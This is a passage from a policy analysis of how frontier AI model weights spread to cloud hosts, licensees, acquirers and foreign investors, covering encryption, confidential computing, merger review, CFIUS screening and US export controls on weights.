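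The opposite view is that a licence places the weights with a company better able to protect them. Microsoft was running large data centres long before OpenAI existed. It also has a strong reason to be careful, because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI and would lose money if the weights leaked. The researchers who received LLaMA had no comparable stake in Meta. If Microsoft was already hosting the weights, the licence may have changed what it could do with them without creating another copy to steal.

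This view is plausible, but a second copy cannot make the first one safer. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its weights from thieves over some period and its investor has a 99 per cent chance. If both have a copy and the risks are independent, the chance that neither loses it is 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, which is slightly worse than if the developer had kept the only copy. The chance rises to 99 per cent only if the developer gives up its own copy and relies on the investor's systems. Whatever the exact numbers, the investor's better security is a reason for the developer to store its weights with the investor, and it can do that through a hosting contract without giving the investor a right to use them.

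The licence therefore seems to affect who may lawfully use the model more than it affects the risk of theft. The first view is stronger on lawful use, at least for Microsoft, because the published terms let it use OpenAI's IP in its own pursuit of AGI. Any added risk of theft depends on whether OpenAI delivers separate copies and how Microsoft guards them. The two companies could publish the terms on both points without revealing prices or technical secrets.

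## Copies running on partners' and customers' hardware

Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, so their weights are stored on other companies' hardware, whether or not those companies are licensed to use them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was training and serving Claude on more than one million Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips. A new agreement gives it up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity. In return, according to Amazon, Anthropic will spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately, with an option for up to $20 billion more.

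Amazon has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. GeekWire reported that the two companies struck a $100 billion cloud deal two months earlier, when Amazon invested in OpenAI. A host that serves rival developers has to protect each developer's weights from the other as well as from thieves.

### From training to sale

A company that hosts training has copies of the model before it is finished. During training the weights are spread across the memory of many chips, and the developer regularly saves a full copy, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware fault doesn't ruin the run. A late checkpoint is nearly as useful as the final model. If the developer saved it before teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, a thief wouldn't need to train the refusals out.

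Each group of chips that answers customers' requests needs a full set of the model's weights in memory. If a model needs 16 chips and a host gives it 16,000, there are 1,000 copies in memory at once. The same staff and software control all of these copies, so they don't create 1,000 separate chances of theft. Counting the organizations that control copies is more useful than counting the copies.

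Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell Claude in two versions. The two versions differ in whose machines run the model and who operates the service, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, *Claude on Google Cloud* and *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

| Service | Whose machines run Claude | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's | Amazon |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon's, though possibly others' for customer workspaces created before 18 September 2026 | Anthropic |
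| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google's | Google |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Google's | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft's | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Anthropic |

Bedrock gives the developer the least access to its own model. AWS's *Data protection* describes a separate "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each region where Bedrock is available. After the developer delivers its model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in that account. The weights presumably go there too, since the software can't run the model without them. The Bedrock team owns and operates the account, and the developer has no access to it.

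Google's own version works in much the same way. *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026) explains that Google provides the machines, balances the load and moves traffic when something fails. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google also sets each model's retirement date, which can differ from Anthropic's. A model can therefore stay in service at Google after Anthropic has withdrawn it from its own customers.

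Anthropic operates both versions on Microsoft Foundry, and only some of its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Microsoft's machines. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 run on Anthropic's infrastructure when customers buy them through Microsoft's portal. Google, by contrast, operates a service that includes both models, even though Anthropic restricts who may use Mythos. Anthropic may have placed the models differently because of capacity or timing rather than security.

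The Foundry example also shows that a cloud company can sell a model without having its weights. Google Cloud's catalogue lists closed models from OpenAI, Meta and xAI alongside Claude, and describes them all as managed APIs. These listings alone do not show that Google holds the weights of each model.

### What the developer can see

When a host operates the service, the developer loses much of the oversight that API access usually provides. On Bedrock, Anthropic cannot read customers' prompts or the service's logs, so it cannot look for misuse itself or check the account for signs that somebody has copied the weights. If the contract ends, Anthropic has to rely on AWS's assurance that the copy has been deleted.

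Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in this way too. It hosts them in its own Azure environment, isolated from any service that OpenAI operates, and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. Anthropic, however, operates Claude itself on the same platform.

Many business customers want this separation because it keeps their data away from the AI developer, but it also means the host has to catch misuse. AWS's rules vary by model, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days so that automated systems can check it for abuse. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, and eligible customers can ask it to keep none. At Microsoft, automated systems select suspicious samples and authorized employees may review them, but approved customers can opt out of human review.

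The versions that Anthropic operates avoid most of this problem. On Azure, for example, content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Microsoft's machines, where Anthropic can review it. Microsoft still owns the hardware, so Anthropic depends on Microsoft's physical security and on the software underneath its own.

### Who holds the keys

Encrypting the weights helps only against people who can't get the key. Encryption at rest, which scrambles stored files, protects against someone who steals a disk but does little against an administrator whose system fetches the key automatically whenever the model starts.

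Poolside, a smaller AI developer, says its models are encrypted at rest in its Bedrock deployment account. AWS's *Data protection* does not specify who holds the keys to a developer's original weights. When a customer adapts a model on Bedrock, the customer can supply its own key, and AWS then creates a grant that lets Bedrock use that key. A developer could protect its original weights with a similar arrangement and cancel the grant if its relationship with AWS broke down, but Bedrock could still decrypt the model until then.

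Microsoft says it encrypts customers' fine-tuned models at rest "when not deployed for inferencing", which means when they are not answering requests. This leaves a gap, because commercial models are answering requests most of the time.

### Copies in other countries

Cloud companies move work between countries, and a data centre cannot run a model without its weights. Larbi and Nardini give the example of a request to Google's global service for Claude. If a region in the central United States is short of capacity, Google redirects the request to one in western Europe.

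Some European copies handle routine requests. Google sells a service that processes requests only in EU regions, and Google Cloud's documentation lists Claude models from version 4.7 onwards, including Claude Fable 5, as available through it. Microsoft offers a comparable EU option for the models it hosts itself, which include OpenAI's. Azure customers can restrict Claude's processing to the US but not to the EU. The weights of at least some recent frontier models are therefore in European data centres, under the control of American companies.

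A copy abroad is within physical reach of another government, whose courts or police may be able to serve an order on the host. It is not necessarily easier to steal, since the same company may run the foreign and domestic sites to the same security standard.

### Copies placed with customers and governments

Some developers let a customer run a model in the customer's own cloud account. Google Cloud sells some partner models this way. The customer controls the account, but Google owns the machines and warns buyers that they "cannot export weights". That restriction depends on Google's software working properly.

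In at least one test, a model on a shared platform gave researchers a way to reach the others. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uploaded a malicious model to a test environment on Google's AI platform, then called Vertex AI. SC Media reported that the model gave the researchers limited, read-only access, which they used to gather information about the system and obtain credentials for the underlying cluster of machines. They could then extract every model in the environment, along with files that customers had used to adapt language models. The researchers took no frontier weights, and Google has fixed the two flaws involved.

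US government agencies often need systems that meet official security standards. Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock if they need FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for unclassified cloud data, or the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover more sensitive unclassified work. AWS operates Claude for these customers, and Anthropic cannot see their prompts. For at least one product, an agent that helps maintain cloud systems, Microsoft does not offer Anthropic's models in its government clouds.

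OpenAI's o3 is even harder for the company to oversee on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, because it runs there on a classified network. Isolating such a network from the internet keeps out most remote thieves, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring how people use the model or switching it off remotely, and someone has to bring in every update. If OpenAI withdrew o3 everywhere else because of a newly discovered danger, the copy on Venado would keep working until someone at the site removed it.

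Whether the laboratory can copy the weights depends largely on who administers the machine. If laboratory staff do, they could probably copy the files unless OpenAI had encrypted them and kept the key. If OpenAI's security-cleared staff do, the laboratory might provide little more than the building and the hardware. The announcement that o3 was running on Venado is compatible with either arrangement.

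### Confidential computing

Confidential computing would fill the gap that encryption at rest leaves, by letting a host run a model that it cannot read. For model weights, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before delivery and keeps the key on a server that it controls.
2. The host starts a machine with a special processor. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
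3. The developer's server checks that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved. If both are right, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that processor can read.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside its protected area and runs the model. The host's administrators see only scrambled data if they look at the machine's memory.

A large model runs on many chips at once, so the system also has to protect the links between them. Otherwise the host could read the weights as they pass from one chip to another.

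This would let a developer undo a delivery, which no contract can do if the host has readable files. The developer could stop sending the key, and the host's files would become useless once its machines restarted. The approved software could also be written to stop unless it received a fresh key every day.

The developer still has to trust the approved software, the key server and the chip. The software must not have a flaw that lets the weights out, because the hardware will protect an approved program even if it leaks. The key server must be secure. The chip must resist attacks by someone who can open the machine and measure its power use or tap its wiring, and a host can try this on its own machines unobserved for as long as it likes. The host can also still see roughly how large the model is and how busy it is, and can turn it off.

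Above all, the developer has to trust the company that made the chip, since that company vouches for every attestation. On Azure, the chipmaker and the host are different companies, because Microsoft runs Claude on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems. Amazon, however, designs its own Trainium chips. If those chips signed the attestations for Amazon's data centres, Anthropic would be relying on Amazon's word that Amazon could not see the weights. Attestation would still protect against a rogue administrator, but much less against a decision by Amazon or a government order that Amazon had to obey.

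It is unclear whether any developer now relies on confidential computing to protect frontier weights. AWS's *Data protection* and Anthropic's descriptions of its hosting at Google and Microsoft do not claim that confidential computing protects Claude's weights. AWS says Bedrock has a "zero operator access" security model, but it uses the phrase to explain how it handles customers' inputs and outputs, not as a promise about the model files.

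### Five holders, a hypothetical example

Claude Opus 5.5 runs on machines belonging to at least three cloud companies, and a developer with government or on-premises customers could easily have five holders of its weights. Suppose each of five holders has a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one holder loses them that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. Over five years at the same annual risk, the chance is about 40 per cent.

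The 2 per cent is invented, and so are the variations below, but they show which assumptions matter.

| Hypothetical case | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|
| One holder at 2 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| Five independent holders at 2 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
| Five holders at 2 per cent, with half of each one's risk coming from a flaw they share | 5.9 per cent |
| Four holders at 1 per cent and one at 6 per cent | 9.7 per cent |
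| Four holders at 2 per cent and one at 20 per cent | 26.2 per cent |
| Four holders at 1 per cent and one at 20 per cent | 23.2 per cent |

Shared software lowers the chance of at least one loss in the third case because losses tend to happen together, so fewer years have any. The common flaw has a 1 per cent chance of exposing every holder, and each holder has a further risk of about 1 per cent of its own. This assumes that sharing software leaves each holder's total risk at 2 per cent. If the common flaw adds to the original 2 per cent instead, the chance of at least one loss rises to 10.5 per cent.

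A shared flaw could also cause a much larger disaster. It raises the chance that all five holders lose the weights in the same year from about one in 300 million, if their risks are independent, to at least one in 100. Losing five copies of one model is hardly worse than losing one, but the same flaw could expose every other model on those systems, including models from rival developers. The holders may also share weaknesses without realizing it. If a developer supplies the software that runs its model at every host, an attacker who corrupts that software before delivery could reach all of them.

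As the fourth case shows, unequal security makes little difference if the average risk stays the same. A weak holder raises the total risk far more when the other holders' risks are not lower to compensate. With one holder at 20 per cent, halving the risk at the other four reduces the total from 26.2 to 23.2 per cent, while bringing the weak holder down to 2 per cent reduces it to 9.6 per cent. A developer with a limited security budget should therefore spend it on the weakest holder first, write strict security duties into that holder's contract, or not send that holder a copy.

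Even these figures probably understate the risk of theft from the holder with weaker security, because they treat theft as random when attackers actually choose their targets. A group that would have failed against Google or Amazon may learn that a less careful organization has the same files, and try there instead.

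## Acquisitions, licence-and-hire deals and insolvency

A developer that chooses its hosts and customers carefully can still end up with an owner who would have chosen differently. AI companies are sold in several legal forms, and the form determines whether the weights move, who owns them afterwards and whether another organization gets a copy.

| Transaction | What the buyer gets | Who owns the weights afterwards | Is there a new holder? |
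|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | The company itself | The developer, under a new owner | Not at first |
| Asset purchase | Chosen files, rights and equipment | The buyer, if the weights are among them | Yes, if the weights are among them |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Staff and a right to use the technology | The developer | Only if the buyer receives a copy |
| Sale in insolvency | Whatever the court or a lender sells | Usually the winning bidder | Depends on the form of the sale |

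### Buying the company

In a share purchase, the developer still owns its weights, and the files can stay on the same machines. SpaceX's purchase of xAI, which makes the Grok models, had much the same effect, although the companies structured it as a merger. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), dated 31 January, most xAI shares converted into 0.1433 of a SpaceX share each. A SpaceX subsidiary would merge into xAI, which would then merge into a second SpaceX subsidiary, whose officers would become those of the combined company. The deal very probably involved frontier weights, since xAI was building Grok to compete with the leading models.

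Control of xAI changed less than this suggests. Elon Musk signed the agreement as xAI's president, and SpaceX's draft share prospectus, *DRS/A #1*, states that he can also decide SpaceX's shareholder votes. He could therefore direct the use of Grok's weights both before and after the merger. A sale to an unrelated company would be a much harder test of xAI's safeguards.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face involves far more models but probably no secret frontier weights. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the company, whose users share more than 3 million models. Anyone can already download the public models, so a new owner makes little difference to their security. Hugging Face also sells tools to organizations that work with closed AI systems, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. If any of them store unpublished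 weights on its servers, Nvidia will control the company that holds these more sensitive files. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to every model builder and to rival chips, but its announcement contains no specific promise about customers' private files.

### Buying the files

In an asset purchase, the buyer gets the weights only if the parties list them among the assets being sold. The seller then delivers the files and, if the sale is exclusive, deletes its own copies. The buyer has no reliable way to check the deletion, so the seller may still have a copy after the sale.

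The largest recent asset deal in AI concerned chips. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* describes Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with the chip company Groq as a non-exclusive deal to buy assets, while Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* describes it as an agreement to license Groq's technology and hire its engineers. Neither mentions frontier weights. The two descriptions have different consequences for ownership, so headlines are not a reliable guide to what changed hands. Semafor also reports a $6 billion "structured agreement" between Nvidia and Poolside, which builds models with downloadable weights. That term could cover a purchase of shares, files or a licence.

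### Hiring the staff and licensing the model

In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer recruits much of a developer's team and pays for a right to use its technology. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, in March 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, investigated it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists five parts:

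- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees and hired almost the whole team, including two co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.
- It bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased Inflection's line of credit.
- It agreed to lend Inflection some of the departed staff for technical support.

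The CMA blacked out the prices, but Tech Monitor gives a total of $650 million.

It is unclear whether Microsoft received Inflection's weights. The CMA found that the licence covered all of Inflection's intellectual property relevant to developing models and chatbots, but it removed the detailed list from the published decision. Weights would be an obvious item on that list, but Microsoft argued that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit, which does not require any files. Inflection also announced that it would offer its latest model, Inflection 2.5, through Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft may have hosted the weights even if the licence did not cover them. The model was probably close to the frontier of early 2024, since it did relatively well against OpenAI's models in Inflection's own tests.

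Google hired fewer people in its August 2024 deal with Character.AI. The start-up gave Google a non-exclusive licence for its "current LLM technology", according to the company statement in CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. The start-up's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with part of the research team. Most of the staff stayed, and the general counsel became interim chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*.

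Google probably did not gain frontier weights from Character.AI. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Character.AI said that many more pre-trained models had become available and that it would make greater use of other companies' models. The description of the licensed technology as "current" also suggests that Google's licence covers only what already existed, whereas Microsoft's licence from OpenAI covers models that OpenAI has yet to build.

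Licence-and-hire deals create a security problem for the company left behind. It still has its model weights, but it may have lost the staff who knew where every copy was stored and who had access to each one.

### When a developer runs out of money

There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer becoming insolvent. xAI had billions of dollars of debt when SpaceX bought it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). If a developer failed in the United States, general bankruptcy law would govern what happened to its weights.

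An insolvent developer or its trustee could sell the weights with a court's approval. The court would mainly look for a fair process and a good price for the creditors. A lender whose loan was secured on the developer's intellectual property could usually bid the debt it was owed instead of cash, and might end up owning a frontier model it had never meant to run. An unpaid cloud host would also have bargaining power, because the weights would already be on its machines.

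If an AI developer went bankrupt and the trustee abandoned a licence, US bankruptcy law would generally let the licensee keep using the intellectual property for the rest of the term. Microsoft could probably rely on this if OpenAI failed. The law also limits the sale of customers' personal data when the bankrupt company had promised to keep it private, but it has no equivalent rule for promises to guard model weights.

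### Where the weights are exposed during a sale

The risk begins with due diligence, the buyer's examination of a company before it commits to a price. The buyer will want to know how well the model performs and who already has rights to it. It can test the model through an API and send specialists to inspect it on the developer's machines, so it doesn't need a copy. The supporting documents are harder to withhold, and they may describe the model's architecture, its training methods and security weaknesses that a thief could exploit. Losing bidders, some of which may be competitors, keep whatever they learned. The developer can limit the most sensitive documents to the bidders' outside advisers, but a developer about to run out of money may be unable to insist on this.

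Between signing and closing, the two companies in a deal are still separate but expect to become one, which gives them a reason to share more than they otherwise would. SpaceX and xAI planned to close their merger two days after the date of the agreement. Nvidia announced its Hugging Face deal in September 2026 and expects to close it in the first half of 2027, so that period will last several months.

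SpaceX and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, developed a model together before SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere was complete. When the companies announced the $60 billion deal in June 2026, SpaceX said it had been "jointly training a model with Cursor" for the past few months, Fortune (2026) reported. They released Grok 4.5 together in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Shah and Kalia, writing for Reuters, date the completion of the purchase to August. The public accounts leave out where the model's weights were held and which employees could copy them. If the sale had collapsed in July, each company might have had to find out what the other had kept.

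The new owner gains authority over the weights on the day the deal closes, even if no files move. The agreement between SpaceX and xAI authorizes officers of the merged company to sign any documents SpaceX needs to establish its title to xAI's assets.

The technical danger in an acquisition probably peaks later, when the developer and its new parent connect their networks and staff accounts. The developer may have spent years limiting who can read its weights. If it then joins the parent's account system, any administrator there who can reset passwords may be able to reach the weights, and so may an attacker who takes over that administrator's account.

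Sharing a project with a related company can also increase the number of companies that hold a model's weights. Electrek (2026) pointed out that SpaceX's filing for investors describes Macrohard, its joint project with Tesla, without disclosing who will own the resulting intellectual property. Musk runs both companies, but Tesla has its own shareholders and systems, and it would become another holder of Grok's weights if the project put them on Tesla's systems.

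The developer's security team may leave at any point in this process. SpaceX could refuse to complete the merger if something did serious and lasting harm to xAI's business, but staff departures caused by the deal's announcement did not count as such harm. SpaceX could not have used that clause to withdraw even if all of xAI's security engineers had resigned over the merger. Nvidia has planned for departures at Hugging Face by setting aside up to about $1 billion in shares for employees who join Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*.

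In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer pays the company for the staff it hires away. Microsoft's promise to lend staff back to Inflection kept experienced people available, but they were now Microsoft employees. If their support work gave them administrator access to Inflection's systems, they could reach the weights even if the licence did not include a copy.

### What binds the new owner

A developer's contracts usually survive a share purchase, because the developer is still the same legal person. Some contracts, however, have a change-of-control clause that lets the other party end the contract if the developer gets a new owner. In an asset purchase, the buyer normally takes on only the contracts it agrees to take.

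OpenAI used such a clause after SpaceX bought Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and withheld future models. It justified this by alleging that Musk's companies had broken earlier contracts. OpenAI had only a limited time after the sale to cancel.

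The remedy works because Cursor depends on OpenAI to keep running the models. It would not recover weights that a developer had already delivered. A developer that licenses out a copy should therefore insist on a right to refuse a sale of the licensee, or at least on deletion of the weights before the sale closes.

A voluntary safety policy gives much weaker protection. The developer can change it, and after a sale the new owner chooses the directors who make that decision. The seller could ask for a contractual promise to maintain the policy, but SpaceX and xAI did not make one a condition of closing. xAI's formal assurances to SpaceX covered its organization, share capital and authority to make the deal, but not its security or safety practices. These assurances all lapsed when the merger took effect. The agreement gave outsiders no right to enforce it.

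Even a written promise needs somebody with a reason to enforce it. Once paid, the seller's shareholders may not care how the buyer runs the model two years later. A better contract would name an outside body that could inspect the new owner's security and sue to enforce the promise. Consumer protection law helps somewhat, since a company that advertises a safety policy and secretly ignores it may be deceiving its customers. But the new owner can avoid this by openly withdrawing the policy.

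Government contracts and statutes are harder to discard. SpaceX and xAI allowed for possibly notifying the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees US contractors' handling of classified information, and for obtaining any consent that xAI's government contracts required. Those rules protect government secrets, so they would cover Grok's weights only to the extent that the weights were part of classified work. A statute on frontier model security that applied to the developer's weights would bind the developer under any owner.

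### Why merger review overlooks weight security

Competition authorities have examined several of these deals against criteria set by law. In the Inflection case, the CMA first had to decide whether a merger had taken place. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", such as employees it could have recruited on the open market. The CMA disagreed, finding that a team with the relevant know-how could be enough to count as a business and that the licence reinforced this conclusion.

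The CMA then asked whether the deal would substantially reduce competition in consumer chatbots or in the large models behind them. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. That test did not cover how well either company would guard the weights, although a developer with few customers can still have a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

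US officials are asking similar questions about Hugging Face. They want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. National security reviews consider who would gain access to sensitive technology, but they mainly cover foreign buyers. When one American company buys another, it is possible that no authority will examine the security of the weights.

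Adding security to merger review has practical advantages. The authority already collects the contracts and internal plans, and it can review licence-and-hire deals that leave the developer nominally independent. If it acts before closing, it can require a plan for who may read the weights while the companies combine their systems. Acting afterwards is much less useful, because the authority can order the buyer to sell the business but cannot ensure that the buyer has kept no copy of the weights. Yet review can start late, as when the CMA opened its formal investigation of Microsoft's deal with Inflection in July 2024, four months after Microsoft announced it.

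One objection is that competition officials are mostly economists and lawyers, not security experts. A vague security test would also give governments another pretext for blocking deals they dislike. NDTV reports that critics have already accused the Trump administration of political intervention at the Department of Justice, which the administration disputes. Security and competition can conflict too, because the biggest cloud companies may be the buyers best able to protect a model and the ones whose purchase would harm competition most.

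The most serious objection is that merger review would miss many of the important transfers. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that the CMA decided Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. The law firm Weil describes a similar result for Google and Anthropic, where the CMA found that Google could not materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy. Yet both partnerships put a developer's models on a cloud company's machines.

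A security duty on every holder of frontier weights would cover those partnerships as well as mergers and would continue after the deal closed, so it seems a better main safeguard than a new test for competition officials to apply. Merger law could still add a short waiting period between signing and closing, in which the buyer shows a specialist security agency how it will control access to the weights. SpaceX and xAI left only a weekend between the two.

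## Government screening of foreign investors

When a buyer is foreign, a government can review the deal for risks to national security as well as to competition. In the United States, the national security review is done by CFIUS, a committee of nine officials chaired by the Treasury Secretary. CFIUS can also review some investments that are far short of a takeover. This matters because an investor with a small stake and a board seat can learn a lot about a developer's models. But CFIUS reviews investments rather than file transfers, so it protects model weights only indirectly.

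### How a CFIUS review works

CFIUS can review takeovers that could give a foreign person control of a US business, some smaller investments in sensitive businesses, and some real estate purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). A business is sensitive if it deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The regulations call such a business a TID US business, for technology, infrastructure and data.

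Filing is voluntary for most deals. The parties must file if a foreign government is acquiring a "substantial interest" in a TID business, or if the business makes a critical technology subject to export licensing. Compute Law Blog, an unsigned legal blog, cites the regulation and puts the threshold for state investors at 25 per cent, combining the stakes of investors that belong to the same state.

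A case can go through up to five steps:

1. The parties send CFIUS a short declaration, which it assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which it reviews within 45 days. After a declaration, CFIUS may still ask for a full notice.
2. CFIUS weighs the threat from the investor, the weaknesses of the business and the likely consequences. The Director of National Intelligence supplies an analysis of the threat.
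3. If the review leaves a risk unresolved, CFIUS investigates for another 45 days. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances.
4. CFIUS may negotiate or impose conditions that reduce the risk, known as mitigation.
5. If conditions are not enough, CFIUS may recommend that the president block the deal. The president has 15 days to decide.

A full notice can therefore take 120 days, or longer if the parties withdraw it and file again, which restarts the clock. In 2025, parties withdrew 58 notices during the investigation and refiled most of them.

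The conditions CFIUS attaches to an investment could protect model weights more than any other part of the process. For example, CFIUS could let an investor buy shares on condition that none of its staff enter the developer's offices or see technical documents. It has been using conditions less often. National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report* counts 15 notices that ended with a mitigation agreement in 2025, about 7 per cent of the total, compared with 23 per cent in 2022. (The Congressional Research Service counts 25 notices with mitigation measures in 2025, apparently using a broader definition.) CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025 but made only 40 site visits that year, down from 79. At that rate, visiting the parties to every agreement once would take almost six years.

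To block a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might harm national security and conclude that no other law deals with the risk adequately. Presidents have blocked 11 transactions since 1990, although two of the orders were not enforced. None of the 11 involved a developer of frontier AI models.

The president can also order an investor to sell a business it already owns. CFIUS clearance largely protects a deal from later action, but CFIUS has no time limit for reviewing a deal that the parties never filed. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, a US audiovisual equipment company it had acquired in 2020. If Jupiter had been an AI developer, Suirui would have had five years to copy its weights.

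CFIUS looks for deals that the parties haven't filed with it, but it pursues few of them. In 2025 it considered "thousands", investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*.

### Control and smaller stakes

Control means the power to decide important matters for a business. An investor can have that power with less than half the votes, for example through a right to veto major decisions.

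An investment without control still falls under CFIUS if the business is a TID business and the investor gets any one of three rights. FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces the regulation:

- access to "material nonpublic technical information" that the business holds
- a seat on the board, a right to observe its meetings or a right to nominate a director
- a say in certain important decisions, other than by voting its shares

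The size of the stake does not matter for this test. CFIUS can review a foreign investor's 1 per cent stake if it comes with an observer seat, but it probably cannot review an 8 per cent stake that comes with none of these rights.

Foreign investors can also avoid CFIUS review by investing through someone else's fund. In an example in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a foreign investor sits on the advisory board of an investment fund that buys into a sensitive company. CFIUS cannot review the investor's indirect stake as long as the investor does not control the fund and has none of the three rights in the company.

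### How export control affects screening

Whether model weights count as a critical technology depends largely on export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists goods, software and technology that may need an export licence. CFIUS treats a listed item as a critical technology if BIS controls it for certain reasons, including national security and regional stability.

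The investor's nationality also matters. The law firm Cooley (2020) explains that, even if nobody plans to export anything, the parties must ask whether the business would need US permission to export its technology to that investor.

In January 2025 BIS added an entry for model weights to the list, numbered 4E091. It applied to unpublished weights from models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach that total in less than 12 days. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes three main exclusions:

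- weights that the developer had published
- models trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model
- models adapted from published weights with only limited further training

BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. The rule required a licence to export covered weights to any country, and BIS planned to refuse most applications outside a group of favoured countries.

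On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, because the department had announced a plan to repeal it without taking the steps to do so. People often mistakenly describe the announcement as a repeal.

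On 19 November 2026, a new BIS rule removed 4E091 along with most of the January 2025 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS also removed a provision that had extended the control to some weights made abroad with US technology.

The new rule covers chips and their remote use. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It is unclear how much of the rule will survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, and that the bill has not become law.

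A foreign investor in a frontier developer must therefore file in fewer situations than before. A state investor must file if it crosses the 25 per cent threshold in a TID business. Other investors must file if two conditions are both met: they gain control or one of the three rights, and the developer makes another critical technology that it would need permission to export to them. Advanced chip designs are one example, since BIS still controls them. Otherwise, filing is voluntary.

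Because the repeal came long after the announcement, a developer whose model met the criteria was arguably making a critical technology until November 2026, even though nobody was enforcing the licence requirement. Pillsbury, another law firm, warned exporters in May 2026 that they might still face liability for the months when it was not enforced, because the government has five years to bring a case. Foreign investors who took board or observer seats in those months could similarly face questions about filings they did not make.

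The Commerce Department has also put export controls on individual models. It restricted two of Anthropic's most advanced models because of concerns that their safeguards against misuse were inadequate, according to Reuters' *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. It lifted the controls weeks later, in June 2026. Anthropic said this followed negotiations with officials, according to CNN's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). It is unclear which legal power the department used, or whether the controls applied to the weights, to foreign customers' use of the models or to both. It is also unclear whether such an order makes a model a critical technology for CFIUS, so an investor who signed a deal during those weeks would have had to guess whether to file.

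### An 8 per cent stake, a hypothetical example

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a foreign state buys 8 per cent of a US developer. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, that stake would cost about $68 billion. Assume that the developer has enough sensitive personal data to be a TID business, and that its model weights are the only thing it makes that might be critical technology. Its best model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would have met the criteria for 4E091.

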